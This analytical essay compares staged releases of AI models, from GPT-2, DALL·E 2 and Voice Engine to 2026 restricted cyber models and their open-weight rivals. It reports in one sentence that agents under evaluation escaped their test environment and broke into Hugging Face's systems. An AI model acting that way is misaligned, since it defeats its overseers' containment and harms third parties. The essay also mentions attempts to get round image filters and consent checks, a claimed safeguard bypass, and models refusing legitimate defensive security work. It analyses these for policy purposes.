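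OpenAI also studied whether software could recognise text that GPT-2 had written. On equal numbers of human and machine texts, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, a simple detector was right 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest. A better detector reached about 95% on the largest, which is still too low for most practical purposes. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 1,000 of them written by a machine, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It correctly flags 950 machine posts and wrongly flags nearly 50,000 human ones, so only about one flagged post in 54 is machine-written. OpenAI estimated in August that a usable system would need an accuracy of 99.9% or more.

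Middlebury's researchers tested a detector that missed most of the adapted models' output but almost never flagged human writing. If such a detector flags even one or two per cent of the posts from a single network of accounts, an investigator has good reason to suspect that the network is posting machine-written text.

The search for real misuse was less informative. OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found people discussing misuse, mostly after the press coverage in February, but no sign that they had the skill to carry it out. The discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues conclude that less skilled offenders were not as immediate a threat as OpenAI had thought, but admit that this method would miss criminal groups and governments.

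A rival's release could do little to reduce this kind of learning. The partners needed the model and some volunteers, and they would still have had both if another company had published a similar model. Someone boasting on a forum about a spam program would be just as visible to the searches whichever model the program used. OpenAI had no usage logs for the published versions, so a rival could not deprive it of that information by drawing misusers away.

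### Did the replication change OpenAI's decision?

In August 2019, after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model as large as the full GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, reported that neither student had any experience with language models. They adapted the code of Grover, a model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Google provided the computing, which would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. On most test texts, the model predicted the next word about as well as OpenAI's. This is a fair measure of general quality, but it does not test how useful the model would be to a propagandist.

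The students gave two reasons for publishing. OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to replicate, and they had shown that it wasn't. They also believed that large language models were the best defence against text from other language models, so a public model would help defenders. OpenAI's later research partly contradicted this belief. A detector built on RoBERTa, a Facebook model that reads text but doesn't generate it, worked better than one built on an equally capable GPT-2.

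According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), the students' reconstructed dataset was instrumental in developing RoBERTa. If so, OpenAI built its best GPT-2 detector partly on the work of the students who had undercut its rollout.

OpenAI considered replication when deciding what to release. In its May update, it wrote that many groups could already train a model like the 355-million-parameter version, and that this had informed its choice. Solaiman and colleagues cite the Brown model and thank both students.

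There is no good evidence that the Brown release brought the last stage forward. OpenAI had already said in August that it planned to publish the full model in a few months, and the four releases, including the last, came about three months apart. By November other organisations had released larger models than GPT-2, but OpenAI said it had kept to its original plan so that the field would have a complete example of a staged release. A company could say this to avoid admitting that other releases had changed its plans, but OpenAI had stated its plan to publish the full model before the students released theirs. Most likely, the prospect of replication shaped the whole schedule and the replication itself changed little.

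The rollout may have lasted as long as it did because other groups held back. In August OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that none had publicly released a full-size model. The Grover team withheld its large versions at first, and Hugging Face, then a small language-software company, kept back its own large model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, built a full-size replica and chose not to publish it after talking with researchers. In *Addendum*, his evaluation of the model, he worried that even an imperfect copy could be a shortcut for someone who wanted a better one. The students at Brown chose to publish, and their decision alone was enough to make a full-size model public, as the unilateralist's curse would predict.

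Restricting GPT-2 also helped to create its rival. Brown University described the students' project as a "small act of rebellion", and Gokaslan says their dataset became a standard tool because OpenAI never published its own. OpenAI was largely unable to find out how far other replication efforts had got, while the students tried several times to reach GPT-2's creators with technical questions and failed. A developer can't treat its head start as fixed, because strict secrecy may push someone to shorten it.

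The cost of replicating GPT-2 kept falling. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put the price of training a model of its class at around $20, though probably for one of the smaller sizes. He was discussing an essay by Jack Clark, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later moved to Anthropic. In hindsight, Clark thought a forecaster could be right about what will happen but misjudge when it will happen and how severe it will be. He considered this a serious problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present policy.

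### DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion, 2022

DALL·E 2 makes pictures from written descriptions. Unlike GPT-2, it ran only on OpenAI's servers, so the company could read requests, refuse them and ban users. OpenAI began in April 2022 with 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, then admitted 1,000 people a week. In July, a paid beta brought in more than a million people. OpenAI removed the waitlist on 28 September, and its *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) reported that more than 1.5 million people were making over two million images a day.

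In *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat* (2022), Casper, Christoffersen and Yew list ten safeguards for DALLE-2, from removing offensive pictures from the training data to blocking the names of famous people and banning persistent offenders. They knew of no clearly successful attempt to get especially offensive images out of the system, although they had seen Reddit users try elaborate wordings and lose their accounts. The essay is hostile to OpenAI, which gives this finding some weight.

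OpenAI said that real use in the early stages had helped it make its filters better at rejecting sexual, violent and other forbidden content. It had also built new ways to detect and stop misuse as a result, and had added features inspired by artists' requests, such as a tool that extends a picture beyond its edges. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that user feedback had led to the decision to let people sell the images they made.

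Midjourney, a rival hosted image generator, began an open beta in mid-July. Later that summer the start-up Stability AI released another rival, the open-weight model Stable Diffusion. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022) noted that both blocked some content but lacked OpenAI's filters, and could produce faces, pornography and gruesome scenes; DALL·E, by contrast, would not draw a realistic President Biden.

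Stable Diffusion was itself meant to have a staged release. Stability AI first let people use the model on its own servers, then planned to give the weights to applicants who supplied an email address and a justification, starting on 22 August. Somebody leaked the weights online a few days before that date. According to Solaiman, the leak came 12 days after hosted access began. On the day of the official release, Willison compared the model's pictures with his earlier DALL·E experiments (*Stable Diffusion Public Release*, 2022). In September, Hugging Face put up a version that had an automatic filter for sexual content and that anyone could use without signing up.

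Twelve days left little time for research between the stages. The safeguard that came with the weights was a classifier meant to catch sexual images, which worked poorly, according to Casper and colleagues, and which users could simply switch off. New tools soon let them adapt the model to a particular person from three to five photographs, and Reddit closed several communities devoted to AI-generated pornography for breaking its rules on intimate images without consent. (Later abuse of open image models belongs with the evidence on observed misuse.)

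Few people seem to have misused DALL·E 2 during its staged rollout, and OpenAI kept learning how to prevent misuse. But within about four months of the model's debut, people could use their own computers to make the pictures that OpenAI refused to make. Casper and colleagues argue that OpenAI shares the responsibility, because it proved that such a system was possible and described much of its method. They point out that OpenAI's long report on the model's risks hardly mentions imitators, and that Stability AI confirmed that DALL·E 2 was a principal inspiration for its rival model. As with GPT-2, the rival grew partly out of the rollout's first stage.

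### Why the waitlist ended

OpenAI said better safety systems had allowed it to drop the waitlist and widen access. In its report that day, VentureBeat also described a growing number of start-ups with more accessible image generators, naming Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. It didn't attribute the decision to competition, though readers could easily draw that conclusion.

OpenAI ended the DALL·E 2 waitlist 37 days after the official release of Stable Diffusion's weights. It may have been responding to that release, or it may have been ready to open access after five months of improving its filters. Both explanations predict a decision in the autumn, so we can't tell from the date which is right.

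It is also unclear whether competition drove the earlier stages. Access had already grown from 1,000 new users a week to more than a million in July, before Stable Diffusion's weights were public, which suggests that their release didn't set off the expansion. But Midjourney's open beta began the same month, and OpenAI could have been reacting to that or to a general sense that the market was filling up.

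Both explanations could also be true. Competition may have given OpenAI a reason to hurry, while the state of its filters determined whether it could. Or the filters may have been good enough by August under a standard that competition had lowered. Outsiders could tell these possibilities apart only if OpenAI had set a standard in advance. For example, if it had announced in April that it would end the waitlist once its filters stopped 99% of a fixed set of forbidden requests, outsiders could have checked in September whether they did. OpenAI's September announcement included neither such a threshold nor a count of blocked requests.

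Misuse reports from the live service couldn't prove that the filters had improved either, because the most determined users may have left for Stable Diffusion after 22 August. OpenAI could have checked by having its own staff run the same forbidden requests through the old and new filters.

### Voice Engine and the public voice cloners

In late 2022, OpenAI developed Voice Engine, which imitates a person's voice from a 15-second recording. Willison (2024), in *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*, was surprised by how little audio it needs. The model needs no training on the individual speaker. It starts from random noise and refines it step by step into speech that resembles the sample, using what it learned from a great deal of other speech. Anyone who has the model can therefore copy a person's voice from any short public clip of them.

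OpenAI first used Voice Engine without letting outsiders clone voices. In September 2023 the model powered spoken conversation in ChatGPT, and in November it powered a speech service for software developers with six preset voices, each based on a short recording by a professional actor. OpenAI had also been demonstrating the technology to policymakers since that summer. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) adds that an internal prototype had informed the company's safeguards, so some of the learning did not require a release.

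OpenAI gave the cloning tool itself to a small group of partners and described their work on 29 March 2024 in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024). One partner, Livox, makes an app for people who can't speak, and others used the tool for translation. The partners promised not to impersonate anyone without consent, and OpenAI marked the audio so that it could trace its origin. In a statement reprinted by FlowingData (2024), OpenAI said the small tests would help it decide "whether and how to deploy this technology at scale". Jeff Harris, a member of OpenAI's product staff, told TechCrunch that the company wanted to understand where the technology was dangerous and to have protections in place. In June, OpenAI was still leaving open whether it would ever release the tool widely, and in March 2025 it was still testing with a limited group.

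By then the public had been cloning voices for two years. ElevenLabs, a start-up that sells synthetic speech, opened its beta in January 2023, and Entrepreneur reported that investors valued it at $1.1 billion by the following January. Also in 2023, Coqui, another speech company, published the weights of XTTS, a model that could copy a voice from a few seconds of audio. A public rival was already 14 months old by the time outsiders could clone voices with Voice Engine, so Voice Engine had no head start.

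Within days of the ElevenLabs launch, users of the anonymous forum 4chan were circulating clips of imitated celebrity voices making racist and violent remarks. ElevenLabs said that misuse was increasing and that it could trace any clip to the account that made it. It soon restricted cloning to paying customers, which gave it their payment details and made abuse slightly more expensive.

A more serious case came on 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's primary election, when thousands of voters received an automated call imitating President Biden and telling them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had hired a magician to make the recording. The magician said he made it with ElevenLabs' software in less than 20 minutes for about a dollar. ElevenLabs suspended the account. The next month the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms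 regulator, made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal, as Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine* (2024) noted in its coverage of OpenAI's preview.

In March 2025 the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports published a test of six voice-cloning products, in which its researchers tried to clone a voice from publicly available recordings without the speaker's consent. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo had no technical barrier and only asked the user to confirm the right to use the voice, by ticking a box or making a similar declaration. Descript and Resemble AI made it harder, for instance by asking for a recorded statement or live speech, but the researchers found ways round these checks too.

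The test shows that someone OpenAI turned away could have cloned a voice elsewhere with little effort. This is evidence about the substitution share but not a measurement of it, because the researchers established what a determined user could do, not how many refused users did it. For the kind of misuse in New Hampshire, which needs one convincing clip and no special skill, the share was probably close to 100%. It may have been lower for a fraud that needs thousands of cloned voices in live conversation, where quality, price and account limits matter more.

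ElevenLabs found out in early 2023 that people would clone celebrities' voices without consent, and the whole industry could read about it. In the test two years later, a tick-box was still the main obstacle to such cloning at four of the six companies, including ElevenLabs. Competitors had plenty of evidence from a rival's release, but they were free to ignore it.

### What partners could reveal and what the public revealed

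OpenAI's partners could show it whether a cloned voice still sounded like the speaker after translation, whether a patient found it useful and whether the consent procedure was practical. They could show it little about misuse, because OpenAI had chosen them for being trustworthy, and they had promised not to impersonate anyone and had reputations to protect. Since none of them was likely to misuse the product, the lack of misuse among them was no evidence that it was safe.

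ElevenLabs' customers revealed much more, and faster. The first to misuse the tool were pranksters. The most prominent political misuse came from an American consultant with a small budget, although many people had been worrying about foreign governments. Tracing could identify an account afterward but did not prevent the calls. OpenAI could learn all this without exposing any of its own users, which is the free-rider's advantage in economists' models of experimentation. The harm fell on the voters who received the calls and the people whose voices were stolen.

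Public incidents are also a biased sample. A call to thousands of voters in an election week was bound to attract investigators, but a grandparent persuaded by a cloned voice to send money probably can't tell whether a machine was involved, let alone whose. Incidents involving rivals' tools could therefore teach OpenAI a lot about pranks and politics but little about fraud, which may well be the larger harm.

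OpenAI could read about ElevenLabs' failures, but only its own users could show whether its audio watermarks survived editing or whether people would fake a consent recording. To find out, it would have had to admit a small number of less trustworthy users and monitor them closely. OpenAI kept the preview to partners instead, a choice that had nothing to do with its rivals.

Fear of misuse may not have been the only reason for the long wait. The United States and many other countries held elections in 2024. In May, OpenAI withdrew one of ChatGPT's voices after the actress Scarlett Johansson objected that it sounded like her, which highlighted the legal and reputational risks. Earlier that month, OpenAI had demonstrated a spoken conversation mode for GPT-4o, a newer model, which Willison warned readers not to confuse with Voice Engine. The company may have lost interest in launching a tool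 that its own newer model was overtaking. ElevenLabs was also already established in the market, so a late entry might have earned little.

OpenAI now sells voice cloning as Custom Voices. It restricts the product to eligible customers, "to ensure safe use", and interested companies must go through its sales team. OpenAI tells developers that a customer who wants to copy a real voice must submit two recordings, a sample of the voice and one in which the speaker consents to the copy. Since late 2026 developers have also been able to create a voice from a written description, without copying a particular person. Nearly four years after it built Voice Engine, OpenAI still hasn't offered cloning to the general public. Its rivals have continued to make cloning more widely available. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lets a team create a voice in its web console from a clip of up to two minutes.

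Restriction has thus become permanent, as in a trusted access scheme, rather than a stage before wider release. OpenAI may think this worth doing even if refused users can go elsewhere, since it avoids responsibility for what they do and avoids being associated with the next robocall. Those are good reasons for a company, but the restriction protects the public only to the extent that rivals' products are worse or harder to get.

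### Three cases and no comparison group

| | GPT-2 | DALL·E 2 | Voice Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| First outside access to the full capability | By May 2019 (partners) | April 2022 | By March 2024 (partners) |
| Less restricted rival | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | Stable Diffusion weights, August 2022 | ElevenLabs, January 2023 |
| Head start | About three months (six from the announcement) | About four months | None |
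| What OpenAI did afterwards | Published the full model in November 2019, as planned | Ended the waitlist in September 2022 | Kept cloning restricted |

A comparable rival release doesn't always end what a developer can learn from a staged rollout. OpenAI's GPT-2 partners still had useful findings to report after August 2019, despite a comparable rival. Rival releases also don't seem to always force a developer to abandon its restrictions, since OpenAI has not opened Voice Engine to everyone even though comparable products exist.

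The cases are much weaker evidence of what usually happens. In all three, a less restricted rival appeared before the developer had finished its rollout. If that happened in only 37% of staged rollouts, a random sample of three would still all show it about one time in twenty (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). These three are not a random sample either. They come from one company, and they are well known partly because a rival appeared and made them controversial, while a rollout without competition would have left less to write about.

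These three cases also can't show what effect the rivals had. GPT-2, DALL·E 2 and Voice Engine differ in the kind of harm they could do, in whether OpenAI published the weights and in how much money was at stake. OpenAI was also much more commercial in 2024 than in 2019. Any of these differences might explain why it published GPT-2, opened DALL·E 2 to all customers and kept Voice Engine restricted. Isolating the effect of competition would require a similar product from a similar company that had no rival, and there isn't one.

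The harm that staging prevented is just as hard to estimate. OpenAI found hardly any misuse of GPT-2, perhaps because nine months of caution worked, or perhaps because the model wasn't good enough to be worth misusing. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely as text generators grew more reliable and coherent. If GPT-2 wasn't good enough to be worth misusing, a full release in February 2019 would also have done little harm, and the GPT-2 rollout would be a poor guide to more capable models.

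A single rollout could supply some of the missing comparison. Suppose, using invented numbers, that out of every 10,000 requests in early August 2022, DALL·E 2 refused 50 for sexual images and 20 for another forbidden kind of picture that Stable Diffusion drew badly. If the figures a month later were 10 and 18, stricter bans would be an unlikely explanation, because they should have discouraged both groups. The much larger fall in requests for sexual images would suggest that more than three-quarters of the people who wanted them had left for Stable Diffusion. OpenAI had the logs to make this comparison, and it would have produced a direct estimate of how many misusers a rival draws away, at a time when other developers were about to face the same problem.

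## Case history: restricted cyber models and their open-weight rivals in 2026

OpenAI first gave its voice cloner to partners it trusted. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, did much the same with a model that could break into computers, in an arrangement it called Project Glasswing. Anthropic chose the users partly because it trusted them and partly because they would have to repair the software that such a model could attack.

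The Chinese developer Z.ai then published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June and of a stronger successor, GLM-5.3, in August. It used a staged rollout of its own for GLM-5.3.

### What Project Glasswing was for

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on 7 April. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that it could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write exploits for them. Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked it for an exploit overnight and had a working one by morning. Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to attack software. The researchers wrote that this ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, which also made the model better at repairing software.

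The engineers' experience suggests that restriction would prevent more harm here than it did for earlier models. Casual offenders can do little more harm with a tool that only experts can use, but a tool that does the expert's work brings them closer to skilled offenders. Open access to such a tool would therefore increase both the number of people doing harm and the harm each can do.

Carlini and colleagues still expected defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run. Their precedent was the fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge amounts of random input until something breaks. Attackers use fuzzers too, but large software projects now run them routinely and fix what they find. Carlini and colleagues worried that, until defenders adjusted, attackers might gain more from the new models if laboratories released them carelessly.

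Anthropic therefore began with about 50 organisations whose software many others rely on. They included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, according to Sivesind (2026) in *Alert*. Anthropic wanted to let them start repairs before similar models became widely available.

Outsiders had to take most of the early results on trust. Anthropic could not describe unpatched flaws, and maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws it had found. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some findings, which reveal nothing by themselves but will let anyone check the full documents later. It promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

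On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. It chose them because an attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major breach could affect more than 100 million people (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic Expands Mythos Access to 150 More Organizations*). Anthropic also predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months (Help Net Security, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*, 2026).

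### Finding flaws and fixing them

On 22 May Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported the results of the first six weeks. The partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and several said they were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. Anthropic concluded that the limit on progress had moved from finding flaws to checking, reporting and repairing them.

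The company had also run the model itself on more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. Far fewer flaws reached each successive step.

| Open-source flaws of high or critical severity, 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by reviewers | 1,752 |
| Confirmed at that severity | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

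Anthropic sent some of the 530 reports without a reviewer's check because the maintainers had asked to receive them directly. The tally for flaws of every severity was worse. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, and to its knowledge maintainers had patched 97 of them, or 6%. Coopersmith (2026) copied these figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

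Anthropic gave several reasons for the low count. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and one reported on 7 April was only halfway through that period. Anthropic might also have missed unannounced fixes. But it conceded that its reports were adding to the work of already overloaded maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down.

It put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. If that average covers only the flaws maintainers had already patched, it is too low, because the difficult ones had not yet been patched.

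Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights 25 days after that count. The next figures came on 6 October, after GLM-5.3 was also out. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scanning had found 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 were of high or critical severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that the data came from only 33 organisations and that over 9,300 patches had been released.

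The 9,300 patches equal roughly 7% of the about 135,000 flaws. The true share of repaired flaws may be higher, since one patch can close several flaws and a company can fix an internal system without publishing anything. Anthropic thinks the number of flaws found is at least five times larger than its survey shows, though it has an obvious interest in a big figure. The published total doesn't separate patches that came out before Z.ai's releases from later ones.

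A patch also protects nobody until people install it, which Landolt and colleagues assumed in their model takes about nine weeks. If so, a maintainer had to publish a patch by about 23 June for users to have it when GLM-5.3's weights came out on 25 August. Only the first 11 of the 20 weeks between Anthropic's announcement and the GLM-5.3 release were therefore much use for writing patches.

### What vetted defenders could show about misuse

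Glasswing deliberately excluded would-be misusers. Its members were established organisations, and those that joined in June had to meet security requirements first. The lessons Anthropic drew in May concerned checking reports, patching and the strain on maintainers, not misuse of the model.

If no partner misused Mythos Preview, that is no better evidence of how strangers would behave than the good behaviour of OpenAI's voice partners was. The logs could still help Anthropic refuse fewer honest people, because they would contain months of requests from known defenders. Security work would remain hard to police, since defenders and attackers looking for the same flaw make similar requests, and Anthropic would still lack a sample of attackers' requests for comparison.

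The partners could also show how much skilled people get out of the model, which helps a developer estimate the worst case. But they were a poor test of the safeguards a public version would need. Anthropic wrote in May that no company, itself included, had developed safeguards strong enough for a model like this. It could test new ones only by having people try to defeat them, and the partners were busy with other work.

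### June: a public version, a shutdown and a free model

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the successor model. Vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5, and the public got Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with safeguards that pass risky security requests to a safer model. A week earlier, Anthropic had said it had not yet developed the safeguards needed for a general release. Outsiders can't tell from the dates whether the work was nearly finished by then or the company had lowered its standard.

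GLM-5.2 can't explain the timing because it was not yet out, but there was other competition. OpenAI had privately launched a model with advanced cyber abilities in April and convened a working group like Glasswing, according to *Anthropic Offers Mythos Upgrade for Cyber Partners and a 'Safe' Version* (2026). The article also reports that both companies had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public and were trying to impress investors. In June OpenAI made a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and more permissive, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. OpenAI's private April launch didn't end Anthropic's head start, because attackers couldn't sign up for either that model or Mythos Preview.

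Three days after Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to disable both models for every user. Sivesind reports that the department cited a claimed way to bypass the safeguards and concern about foreign access, and that Anthropic complied within hours but disputed how serious the weakness was. Even if Anthropic was right about the severity, three days of public use had revealed a claimed weakness. Two months of vetted use were unlikely to reveal one, because the partners had little reason to look for it.

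Around 13 June, the day after the order, Z.ai opened GLM-5.2 to every subscriber of its coding service. It published the weights on 16 June, according to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *GLM 5.2 Is Out* (2026) reproduces a statement in which the company objected to advanced AI becoming a privilege that a few could monopolise and revoke at any time. Z.ai said its answer to outside restrictions was complete openness. The suspension also gave it a commercial opportunity, since developers who had relied on Fable 5 needed a replacement, as South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* observed. (Zhipu is Z.ai's older name.)

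On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed about 100 vetted American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 stayed offline longer. For ten days, anyone could download GLM-5.2 while none of Anthropic's customers could use Mythos 5.

The evidence is too weak to support Sivesind's headline that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding flaws. The independent test he cites, by the security company Semgrep, covered one type of flaw and compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, rather than with Mythos. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Carlini and colleagues had found that Opus 4.6 almost never built an exploit on its own. The open-weight model Z.ai released in June was therefore roughly equal to the generation before Mythos.

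Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that GLM-5.2 was dangerous enough. He says no single task limits most of the criminal economy, so an AI agent that helps with many tasks in private could change it deeply. On this view, losing usage logs matters more than the last bit of added skill.

GLM-5.2 also cost about half as much to run as the leading American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Sivesind writes that people can run it privately on consumer-grade hardware, but that is optimistic for a model with 744 billion parameters. Professional gangs could afford the necessary machines more easily than the casual offenders whom restriction holds back most effectively.

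### Z.ai's eleven days

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it completed security assessments and strengthened the safeguards. In a Reuters report by Baptista and Chen, Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI said he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly delaying open weights for safety reasons.

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2's base model further, and wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". The company had deliberately trained the model to find flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported, but it did not expect the model's ability to exploit them to develop so quickly. In Z.ai's own tests, the model roughly equalled Mythos 5 at finding flaws but remained well behind it at turning them into working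 attacks.

Z.ai gave the model to selected launch partners first and said it would widen that group over time. It reserved the most sensitive cyber functions for users it had vetted through a trusted access programme.

Ordinary access to GLM-5.3 was wide. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the model as available through Z.ai's API and through subscriptions starting at $18 a month. Axios described a programme open only to selected security partners, but that restriction probably applies to the sensitive functions. Thousands of people outside the programme could therefore have been using the hosted model while the partners tested it, which made this stage more informative about misuse than Glasswing was.

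The hosted stage also lasted only 11 days. Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days before its own deadline, according to *GLM-5.3* by the Italian technology firm noze.

In 11 days, partners can attack a model and report what they find, and a developer can see from its logs which filters block honest customers. The developer can also retrain the model to decline some requests it had been accepting. Rare or slow misuse is harder to detect in that time. If the service saw one serious case of misuse a month on average (an invented rate), the chance of seeing none in 11 days would be about 70%, so a clean record would be weak evidence that serious misuse is rare. A careful attacker might also wait for the weights, because Z.ai had said when it would release them.

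That announced date also limited how much the logs could affect the release. Z.ai promised to finish its assessments first, but its announcement, as Reuters reported it, set no standard for the model to meet. Anthropic, by contrast, restricted Mythos Preview in April without saying when the restriction would end. If Z.ai was going to publish in late August regardless, its observations could improve the safeguards but could not inform the decision to publish. Its early release is equally consistent with a reassuring assessment and with one that could not have delayed it.

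After Z.ai released the weights, it could no longer see or stop people running their own copies. It had acknowledged on the social network X that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model. The trusted access tier also lost most of its purpose. Z.ai can still ask who wants to use the sensitive functions on its own servers, but anyone can get the same abilities from the weights, unless it published a weaker version than the one it hosts. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged the model's safeguards too weak to hold back malicious users. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, though their test compared the two companies' models directly.

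Z.ai kept one control over GLM-5.3, through its licence. A company that sells access to hosted models and has revenue above $10 billion in any twelve months must pass a Z.ai security review before using GLM-5.3 commercially. Applying the clause to large hosts makes sense because they can see what they run and could monitor it. It doesn't apply to smaller hosts, and criminals are likely to ignore it. It also doesn't cover GLM-5.3 Flash, a version less than half the size that Z.ai published under a standard permissive licence. By 2 September people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the full model 94,403 times, and volunteers were sharing compressed versions that need less hardware.

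### How much time the restriction bought

The length of Anthropic's head start depends on which release counts as a comparable, less restricted system.

| Release | Date | Weeks after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 weights | 16 June | 10 |
| GLM-5.3 on Z.ai's servers | 14 August | 18 |
| GLM-5.3 weights | 25 August | 20 |

GLM-5.2 is a poor candidate for a rival to Mythos Preview because it was closer to Opus 4.6. GLM-5.3 is a better one, at least for finding flaws. The 20-week lag fits the four to seven months reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute. In June, Anthropic still thought rivals were six to twelve months away, but GLM-5.3's weights arrived 12 weeks later.

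Fasano and colleagues argue that the time was well spent because Glasswing let trusted defenders find more than 10,000 flaws before malicious actors had a similar model. They write that "those models have now arrived". Their argument depends on attackers lacking such a model in the meantime, not on restriction having slowed Z.ai down. There is no sign that it did, and GLM-5.3 might have come out in August whatever Anthropic did in April. If Landolt and colleagues' model is right, releasing Mythos Preview to everyone in April would probably have favoured the attackers.

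However, that benefit should be measured by the number of serious flaws that users had closed by late August and that attackers would otherwise have exploited, not by the number found. A flaw that a partner has found but not fixed is as open to an attacker with GLM-5.3 as one that nobody has noticed. Nobody can observe which of the closed flaws attackers would have exploited. As for how many were closed, the May count of 75 patches out of 530 suggests that volunteers were far behind, while Mozilla's 271 fixes show that a company repairing its own code could move quickly.

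Sivesind draws the opposite conclusion from the June releases. He argues that the restrictions on Mythos rested on the assumption that they would meaningfully slow adversaries' access to equivalent capability, and that this assumption did not hold up once GLM-5.2 was released. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo told him that the most advanced AI capability was now available to all. This is a fair objection to export controls meant to keep a capability out of foreign hands, but a weaker one to Glasswing, whose stated purpose from the start was to prepare for when others would have such models.

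Some security researchers doubted that Mythos was as unusual as the decision to restrict it suggested. Axios reported in June that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without it, and that the security firm Aisle claimed its own system did better in several tests. If that is right, skilled attackers had alternatives in April, and the restriction protected the public mainly from people who could not find such flaws without the model. Aisle sells a competing product, so its claim needs independent testing.

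As with DALL·E 2, the restricted release of Mythos may have encouraged rivals. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to this kind of closed access. The Chinese security firm 360 had already announced a flaw-finding system in June and claimed, without independent confirmation, that it equalled Mythos. Z.ai probably wanted a strong coding model anyway, but Anthropic's announcement gave it a specific model to beat and let it respond to complaints about closed access.

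### Defenders who could not get in

The complaint was that a few closed-model companies controlled tools that every defender needs. Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have them too. It launched an "Open Source Shield" to audit selected projects and lend them its models. It also published a ledger of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. This was mixed news for maintainers, who were already overloaded and were now receiving reports from two companies.

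The best evidence that safeguards hinder defenders comes from Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face investigated, leading American models refused to help because of their safeguards, so it turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that was useful because it refused less. Fewer refusals would also help an attacker, but in this incident the defender needed the open-weight model, and the attack came from agents from a laboratory that restricts its models.

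An open-source security researcher, speaking anonymously to Axios, said he uses leading models to see how abilities such as finding flaws are developing. He feared that restricting the American models would leave defenders less able to anticipate what was coming. Ram Varadarajan, head of the security company Acalvio, told Sivesind that limits on domestic access left adversaries with an unrestricted weapon and denied American defenders the tools to counter it. He cited the June shutdown, when a government order cut off even the vetted partners. That episode is better evidence about governments switching models off than about a developer choosing its first users.

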